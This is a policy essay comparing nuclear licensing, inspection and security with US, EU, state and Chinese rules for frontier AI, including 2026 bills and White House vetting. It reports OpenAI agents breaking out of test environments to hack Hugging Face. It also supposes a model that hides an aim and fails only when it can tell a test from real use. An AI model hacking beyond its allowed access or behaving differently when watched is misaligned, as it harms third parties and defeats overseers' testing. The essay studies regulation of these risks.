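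A smuggler who extracted the secret key could defeat the test by leaving an impostor machine near the trusted computer. Someone could also disconnect the chip from the internet. It would then fail to respond and an official would have to go and look for it, but that is better than discovering the smuggling years later. Nvidia has developed software that lets customers track their chips, but it opposes any built-in switch for disabling them remotely, arguing that hackers would find it. Location reporting does not require such a switch, but it would not reveal who was renting the chip, so officials would also need the November rule.

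### Falling costs, theft and open weights

The comparison between chips and uranium works best for the first developer of a new ability and gets worse with time. Physics limits how far engineers can reduce the plutonium in a bomb, but the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If better methods cut it by two-thirds each year, a model that needed 29,000 chips for 100 days would need only about 1,070 chips for the same period after three years. A data centre with 760 chips, the limit under the November rule, could then train it in less than five months. The strict limit therefore looks more reasonable as a precaution against future methods than as a response to present ones.

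A thief who takes 8 kg of plutonium leaves the plant 8 kg short, but copying a file of model weights removes nothing, so even perfectly accurate accounting cannot detect it. Copying is also quick. A one-terabyte file, a plausible size for a large model, takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Companies can slow theft by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At one megabit a second, the same copy would take three months, and someone might detect it before it finished. Anthropic began to introduce such limits in 2025. A law could make them compulsory, along with checks on staff and separate storage for the most valuable files. These measures would be the closest AI equivalent of the guards and fences around plutonium. As with plutonium, they would have to prevent even the first theft, because a state that obtained a copy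 would have no reason to return it.

Export law largely permits companies to publish their model weights, which removes even that protection. The regulations generally exempt software that its makers have distributed widely, so a company that posts its weights online for anyone to download may be in a safer legal position than one that sells supervised access to foreigners. The exemption makes sense for textbooks and ordinary programs, and on free speech grounds, but it is a strange way to treat a dangerous model.

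American rules do not bind foreign developers. Michael Aaron Cody, in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), argues that the order against Fable 5 was hard to sustain while similar abilities remained available elsewhere. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further, arguing that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, though they think the United States could regulate AI better at home without stifling competition. Their claim about export controls is probably right in the long run, but chip controls can still limit how many models a rival trains and how many customers it can serve, which matters even when the rival already has good weights.

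## Licensing and inspection: nuclear plants and the AI bills in Congress

The June 2026 export order took two of Anthropic's models off the market before anyone had agreed on a safety test for models. Licensing sets the test in advance, and a company may not begin a dangerous activity until it has satisfied the regulator. The United States has required licences for private nuclear power since 1954, and several bills in Congress would apply parts of the same system to frontier AI.

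### A reactor's route to a licence

Southern Nuclear applied to the NRC in March 2008 for a licence to build and run Vogtle 3, a reactor in Georgia. The main part of such an application is a safety analysis report, which describes the site and the design and analyses the events the plant must withstand, such as a burst cooling pipe or an earthquake. NRC engineers check the calculations, send back questions and write their own evaluation, which a committee of outside experts reviews. People who can show that the plant would affect them may contest the application before a panel of the agency's judges, and in Vogtle's case the commissioners also had to hold their own hearing.

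The commissioners granted the licence in February 2012 by four votes to one. The chairman dissented because the licence did not require the company to make the improvements that regulators were drawing up after the previous year's meltdowns at Fukushima. Southern Nuclear could now build the reactor, but it could not load fuel until the finished plant had passed nearly 400 inspections and tests listed in the licence, which took until August 2022. Vogtle 3 began commercial operation in July 2023, about seven years late. The licence review took four of the fifteen years, and construction took most of the rest.

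Companies building older reactors got a construction permit first, then applied for an operating licence when the plant was nearly finished. Shoreham, on Long Island, cost about $6 billion, but the county and the state refused to help plan an evacuation, and the plant closed without entering commercial service. In 1989, the NRC introduced the combined licence, which Vogtle later used, to settle most disputes before construction. An AI law that required approval only for finished models would create the same risk as the older system, since a developer could spend a billion dollars on training and then learn that it may not sell the model.

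The company bears the burden of proof throughout the process. The NRC may license a plant only if it finds reasonable assurance that the public will have adequate protection, so it must deny the license if the evidence is inconclusive. A law that merely lets officials block dangerous products puts the burden of proof on the government instead.

### Resident inspectors and shutdown orders

Since 1978 the NRC has stationed resident inspectors at power plants, normally at least two to a site. They can go anywhere in the plant without notice, read its records and watch the operators in the control room. They are federal employees, and the NRC reassigns them after seven years at most so that they don't grow too close to the plant's staff. Fees from the industry cover most of the NRC's budget, but a plant's owner cannot choose the inspectors or negotiate their pay.

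A reactor's licence requires its operators to shut it down under certain conditions, for instance if a backup generator stays out of service too long. The NRC can also order an immediate shutdown. On 31 March 1987 it closed both reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. There had been no accident, but the reactors stayed closed for about two years while the owner changed its managers and retrained its staff.

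### Why Congress split the AEC

Inspection achieves little if the agency in charge is determined to see the plants run. By the early 1970s many critics thought this was true of the AEC. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the AEC's narrow reading of a new environmental law made "a mockery" of it. In small-scale tests in Idaho, emergency cooling water had also failed to reach a simulated reactor core. The AEC issued interim rules on emergency cooling, but at hearings from January 1972 into 1973, experts from its own laboratories questioned whether the rules were strict enough.

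The same commissioners were promoting a rapid expansion of nuclear power, so even their sound safety decisions looked suspect. This gave the industry its own reason to want a separate regulator.

### Calculating the chance of a meltdown

For two decades regulators licensed reactors without calculating how likely an accident was. Engineers chose the worst accident they considered credible and required the plant to survive it, with a containment building in case they were wrong. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, which Norman Rasmussen of MIT directed, estimated the risk using probabilistic risk assessment. In this method, analysts begin with an event that disrupts the plant, list the safety systems that must then work, and multiply the chances that they fail.

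Suppose that a plant loses outside power once in 25 years. Each of its two diesel generators fails to start one time in 50, and one time in 10 the crew cannot restore power before the core overheats. The yearly chance of this accident is:

1/25 × 1/50 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 1.6 in a million

Analysts add up many such sequences. The multiplication assumes that the generators fail independently. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that a single cause, such as a flood, disables both, the result rises to 5.6 in a million.

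The NRC's benchmark is about one core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year), or about one a century for the roughly 95 American reactors. Worldwide, the rate has been higher, with five large power reactors at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima suffering severe core damage in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or one per 4,000. Three of the five failed together when a tsunami flooded Fukushima's backup power.

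Rasmussen's team had estimated one accident per 20,000 reactor-years. Reviewers found that the study understated its own uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the team had also warned that small leaks and human error mattered more than the large pipe break engineers had concentrated on. In March, a stuck valve and confused operators caused the accident at Three Mile Island. Risk assessment has been better at finding a plant's weak points than at predicting how often plants will fail.

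### Three bills on frontier AI

House committees approved 11 AI bills in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By early December, there were three serious bills on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

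| | US power reactors | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | In force since 1954 | Representatives Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats) and Maloy (Republican) | Senator Schiff (Democrat) | Representative Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who tests | The company, with NRC inspectors checking | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
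| What the government can block | Construction, fuel loading and operation | Release of models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Release of any advanced model without approval | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards |
| State law | States may not regulate radiation safety | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |
| Timing | Approval comes before construction | Emergency orders almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Introduced on 3 December 2026 | The July version allowed 180 days for writing rules |

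Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, comes closest to nuclear licensing because a company would need approval before every release. Hashim and colleagues think it would effectively write the Trump administration's informal vetting into law. In September, Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had praised the idea of placing "truly independent monitors" inside the companies. The SAFE AI Act would go further by making the monitors government employees.

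SAFE would also require tests before a company uses a model internally. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments" and hack other firms. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. A rule that required tests only before release would not cover such an incident. The nuclear rule applies when the company loads the fuel, because a reactor can hurt people before it has sold any electricity.

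The most unusual clause in SAFE would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the resources used in development. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Their main complaint is that most of the law would not take effect for 18 months. If developers replace their best models every six months, they would release three generations in that time.

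Trahan's FRONTIER Act has changed the most. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that she and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years. The version they introduced in July, H.R. 9925, graded duties by the developer's size and set uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the July bill cut the deadline for reporting a safety incident from 15 days to 72 hours, and that three of its four definitions of a critical incident required no actual harm. Nuclear regulators similarly collect reports of failures that hurt nobody.

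The July text set a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). Anthropic took in about that much revenue every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Fines of this size would matter only if violations accumulated, whereas shutting down a product, as the NRC shut down Peach Bottom, would hurt any company immediately.

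Its verifiers would assess each very large developer's own safety framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), twelve companies published such frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and emerging legislation increasingly treats them as a form of outside accountability. Without a federal standard, however, a company can pass an audit by following a weak framework. This is the main reason to prefer SAFE's approach, in which the government decides what counts as safe.

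All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business and has run a programme to export American AI since 2025. The AEC's history should have made this conflict of interest obvious. An independent commission like the NRC would be a better home for the regulator, although Trump's dismissal of an NRC commissioner in June 2025 shows that formal independence has limits.

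None of the bills is close to passing. SAFE is still a discussion draft, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

### Other proposals in Washington

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, made a licensing proposal under which the Energy Department, which also maintains nuclear weapons, would evaluate advanced AI systems. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that officials would use the results to design a permanent evaluation system. A House text from June 2026 would instead put a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, within 60 days (House Science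 Committee, 2026).

In autumn 2026, Senate negotiators considered a duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. The Commerce Secretary could have asked a company to prove it was taking those steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let Washington block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. A duty of care can cover unforeseen dangers, but companies learn what "reasonable" means only when an official or a court tells them. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. It was not among the three bills that Hashim and colleagues counted in December.

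Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a framework of six principles on 7 October. It covers catastrophic risks and other harms and includes a federal role in testing (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Londono (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, replied in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal law would help only if it replaced the states' rules, because differing state rules are costly and confusing. By contrast, consumer and safety groups had asked the Senate in September for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits, with states free to add to them, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

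Nuclear law partly supports Londono. In a 1983 case about California's moratorium on new plants, the Supreme Court held that only the federal government may regulate radiation safety, though a state may refuse plants on economic grounds. But a federal nuclear regulator was already operating by then. If Congress overrode state AI laws before creating a federal AI regulator, nobody would enforce AI rules in the meantime.

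*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned document of November 2026, borrows most directly from nuclear practice. It proposes that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the security and health agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and each level would have its own safeguards. Federal examiners inside the leading companies would have full access to facilities and models, but no authority over business decisions or what a chatbot may discuss.

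The scale is based on the Energy Department's classification of its nuclear facilities. Category 1 facilities could cause serious harm beyond the site, category 2 within it, and category 3 only close to the accident. The category depends largely on how much radioactive material a building holds, which staff can weigh. An AI model's hazard level would be less certain, because a better prompt or a little extra training may reveal an ability that the tests missed.

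### What the companies want

The companies' leaders ask for regulation, but not the regulation in SAFE. In 2025 Amodei called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "too blunt" and urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework of June 2026 went further, and the company turned it into a draft bill that leaked in October.

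The draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the draft would override some state laws.

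*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill might make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. This is plausible because, under Justice Jackson's test in the Steel Seizure case, a president's power is weakest when used against the will of Congress. If Congress let the government block releases only above the limits in Anthropic's draft, a court might read the law as forbidding improvised orders below them, such as the one against Fable 5. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after the criticism.

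A requirement of imminent harm suits an emergency power but is a poor test for a licence. The NRC can refuse a plant permission to load fuel even when no meltdown is imminent.

OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law in 2026. Its main elements are evaluations for severe risks, comparable transparency reports, outside audits and a rule that links government purchasing to safety. Hassabis has emphasized an international institution more, with the IAEA as a guide.

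### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A laboratory could pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

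They suggested using perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text, which was an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If a better model gives it one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Perplexity falls fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, so in principle a regulator could require permission for any model with a perplexity below a set level.

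Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the company's perplexity figures on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. That method rewards a model for completing tasks, and can make it much better at programming or hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text.

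Kaplan's objection is strong. A reactor licence also contains such a limit, 3,400 megawatts of heat for Vogtle 3, and the owner needs the NRC's approval to raise it. The limit works because heat output is closely related to the danger, and operators cannot evade it by producing a different kind of heat. No single AI score has these properties yet. CAISI could combine limits on training compute with tests of particular dangerous skills, which would be clumsier than a single score but harder to evade. A statute would also spare the companies the antitrust risk of agreeing on limits among themselves.

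### Licensing without a failure record

A reactor analyst can estimate how often a diesel generator fails because thousands of similar generators have run for decades, but a new AI model has no such record. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, OpenAI's blueprint depends on evaluation methods and measures that do not yet exist. The same is true of most of the bills.

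Sheer numbers of tests are not the obstacle. If a model has a chance p of failing on each trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that p is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials with no failures:

(1 − 0.0001)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

A computer can run that many tests quickly. But the answer holds only if the tests resemble real use, and people trying to misuse a model will look for the rare prompt that works. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release. Unlike a diesel generator, a model might also time its failure to do the most harm, if it had a hidden aim and could tell a test from real use.

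In the generator example, a small common cause more than tripled the risk. Copies of an AI model share all its faults, so common causes may account for nearly all of the risk from AI. An old model's track record is also of limited use in judging a new one, because a more capable model can fail in ways its predecessor could not.

Because of these difficulties, regulators cannot yet set a meaningful AI version of the one-in-10,000 benchmark. They could still license AI, since the AEC approved dozens of reactors before anyone had a credible figure for the risk. It did so by analyzing worst-case accidents and requiring several layers of protection. An AI regulator could similarly identify the worst plausible misuse and require enough safeguards that the others still hold if one fails. Containment is the weak point of this approach, since a reactor does its job inside a thick building, but a model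 is useful because people outside the company can reach it.

Nuclear security is a better precedent for regulating AI misuse than nuclear accident analysis is. The NRC defines an attacker that a plant's guards must be able to defeat, rather than estimating the probability of a terrorist attack, and at least once every three years it has a trained team stage a mock assault. An AI regulator could also define its attackers, perhaps as a biology graduate with six months and $100,000, and pay experts to play that role. A developer whose safeguards failed would have to fix them before release. This would give companies a definite standard without requiring the regulator to estimate how many such attackers exist.

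### Delay, competition, expertise and capture

The White House warns that heavy regulation could slow innovation and help China, according to Biometric Update. SAFE's evaluators could keep any delay short by working inside the company while it trains a model. SAFE's limits on growth are much harder to justify than a safety test because they would hold back only American developers unless other countries accepted similar limits.

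Finding qualified evaluators will be difficult. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the July bill for establishing the office of its chief regulator in a single line and giving that official 180 days to write all the required rules. The NRC could recruit people whom the navy had trained to run reactors. No public institution trains people on frontier models at a similar scale, so the government would have to hire from the companies it regulates and pay much more than it usually does.

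That leads to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. A $50 million compliance programme would equal about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that took in $200 million. The July FRONTIER Act reduces this problem by applying its independent assessments only to very large developers.

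Capture can also make inspectors lenient, and auditors paid by the companies are the most vulnerable. The July FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors check every year whether the verifiers remain independent. ARI's August framework (2026) proposes starting with government examiners and bringing in private verifiers only when the market is strong enough to resist capture.

Government examiners can also back down. In late 2001, NRC staff suspected cracks in the reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and drafted an order to close it by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC let the reactor run until mid-February. Workers then found that acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only a lining roughly one centimetre thick to hold back the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had waited largely to spare the company expense.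 Resident inspectors had been on site throughout. Because their presence was not enough, an AI law should also require examiners to put their warnings in writing and the regulator to publish its reasons when it overrules them.

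## Rules now in force, voluntary pledges and White House vetting

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed any of the licensing bills, so American AI companies are subject to European and state laws, have made voluntary pledges, and receive requests from the White House. These laws mostly require disclosure and let developers decide whether to release a model. During 2026 the White House influenced release decisions far more directly, although no AI statute gave it that power.

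### The binding rules

| | European Union | California | New York | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Interim Measures on generative AI |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2023 |
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for those with revenue over $500 million | Developers above 10^26 operations with revenue over $500 million | Services open to the public in China |
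| Main duty | Assess and reduce serious risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Pass a security assessment and register |
| Time to report an incident | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Set by general cybersecurity rules |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
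| Clearance needed before release | No | No | No | Yes, for most public chatbots |

The AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based. Each developer must document its model, explain it to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights.

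A code of practice from July 2025 spells out these duties. Companies that sign it agree, for example, to report a theft of model weights within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds Meta, which has to show in some other way that it complies.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, and tell a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a company that refuses. A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue, which makes testing cheaper than paying the fine. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027, but they kept the main duties of frontier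 developers in place.

California's SB 53 relies on public disclosure. A large developer must explain publicly how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and publish a report with each new frontier model. It must also send summaries of the risks from models it uses internally to the state's emergency services office. It may not punish employees who report dangers. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic later used the same figures in its draft bill. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties under the law.

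Because each company writes its own framework, a company that promises little can easily comply. The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm, and the fourth requires a model to deceive its own developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so it is doubtful that the law required a report. A class action over the break-in nevertheless cites the law to argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence for OpenAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

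New York's legislature originally wanted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments dropped the ban and copied much of California's law. New York gives companies less time to report incidents than California does, and is creating an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee the companies, which will pay for it. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require third-party audits of AI models.

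China comes closest to licensing. A chatbot that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before its launch, and its maker must register it with the internet regulator. The accompanying technical standard requires the company to prepare at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a separate list of forbidden questions. The first item on the standard's list of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", so much of the system is political censorship. The measures do not cover even dangerous models if the company does not offer them to the Chinese public.

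The State Council, China's cabinet, put a comprehensive AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but China had not enacted one by December 2026. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, mentions AI risk monitoring but sets no specific duties for frontier developers.

### The order against state laws

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the order was meant to protect AI innovation from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". The order could not cancel state laws. Congress could have, but in July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on state AI rules.

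The order therefore relied on indirect pressure. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome state laws, and raised the possibility of using federal grants as leverage (Gao, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

The results have been modest. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems, and Colorado replaced the law in May. But SB 53 took effect on schedule, and Illinois adopted its audit requirement seven months after the order. By late September, according to Duball, Trump was also still opposing federal legislation, which weakened the argument that a national standard should replace the states' rules.

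### The June order

The administration's approach changed after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein's *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), officials drafted an order on voluntary review of new models, with a 90-day window before release, and invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May. The White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their flights. David Sacks had called the president that morning, reportedly to pass on fears that a voluntary system would become a licensing system and slow American companies down.

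Trump's supporters were divided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had asked him to make testing compulsory. On 2 June, Trump signed a revised order. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) calls it a fundamental shift from the earlier hands-off approach.

Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director bases this decision on classified tests of the models' hacking ability. A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", such as power grid operators, for early access.

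The order places the 30 days before the release to trusted partners, so the public launch could come later still. News reports usually describe the period as a review before public release. The order defines covered models only by their hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a biological virus would not be covered.

The order states that it authorises no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" and creates no rights enforceable in court. On 26 May, when the plan seemed to have been abandoned, Frazier and Rozenshtein had written that this administration would go no further than voluntary measures. Within three weeks the Commerce Department had gone further, using export law to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

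### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

On 26 June, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. OpenAI judged that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. It said it had limited the release at the government's request and did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

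CAISI then examined the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI launched the model publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission, but a White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026), 8 July).

The official was right that no statute required permission. But OpenAI agreed to the restriction two weeks after the government forced its main rival's best models off the market. Jessica Ji, a Georgetown University analyst whom Gao quotes, calls this a system of soft compliance, in which a company cannot really refuse once the White House decides that a model endangers national security.

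On 17 July CNBC reported that officials had gone further and were deciding which organisations could use the strongest models. Anthropic had chosen the partners for Mythos through its Project Glasswing, and OpenAI ran a similar programme called Daybreak. According to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), both lists now needed government approval, though the White House again said that participation was voluntary. Quartz (2026) describes the mechanism as a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle. The June order had also created a clearinghouse, but its job was to find and repair software flaws, and it had no authority over a company's customers.

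Choosing who can use a model gives the government more power than testing it does. A bank with early access can find its own weaknesses before criminals do, while a competitor without access has to wait. DW reported that the administration had not revealed how it would vet organisations for access to Mythos or what criteria it would use. Representative Lori Trahan, sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complained that there was no law, process or oversight.

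### A framework that the public cannot read

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. On 4 August officials showed their design to more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, but refused to publish it. Outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended or heard about the meetings, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that day.

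The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. It excludes open-weight models. During the 30 days, a developer would limit its own employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. No single office is in charge of the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions close to the finished product, which makes the test more realistic but leaves less time to correct a serious fault.

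Excluding open-weight models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall them after release. The exclusion makes more sense as a concession to the companies that publish them, or as an admission that a voluntary scheme cannot bind developers in China.

*‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for so important a technology. On 9 September, 28 organisations, ranging from the left-leaning Public Citizen to the free-market Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepts that parts may have to stay secret, but argues that showing the rules only to the largest companies could entrench those companies. Open-source developers had mostly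 missed the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described it as a de facto licensing system.

### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House then asked the companies to police themselves. Trump, Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Zuckerberg, Brockman, Huang and Musk signed the accord of 29 September. Each company promised to adopt internal controls that monitor its models and keep them from hacking other systems, to have an independent auditor check those controls, and to set up a board committee to review the auditors' reports. The accord adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

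Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The evidence for that praise was mixed. The day before the signing, OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, as a responsible company should. On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI had ignored its staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in (Duball). Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies were already doing, or had already promised, some of what they pledged.

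In early October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to follow up. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic; Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025; and Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

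The task force has no statutory authority, as Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes. It nevertheless started work in mid-October by telling laboratories to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December it agreed the first dates with the six companies:

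| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aimed to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

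Stan observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They may also start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against, and each company will set its own standards. There is still no penalty for missing a date. The Federal Trade Commission might have some power, because it can sue companies that deceive consumers, and a public safety promise that a company never meant to keep could count as deception. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the commission.

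### The nuclear industry's own inspectors

Self-policing has worked fairly well in nuclear power. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. That December, the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to spread warnings. In the accident, a valve had stuck open. The same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier, but the operators at Three Mile Island had not heard about it.

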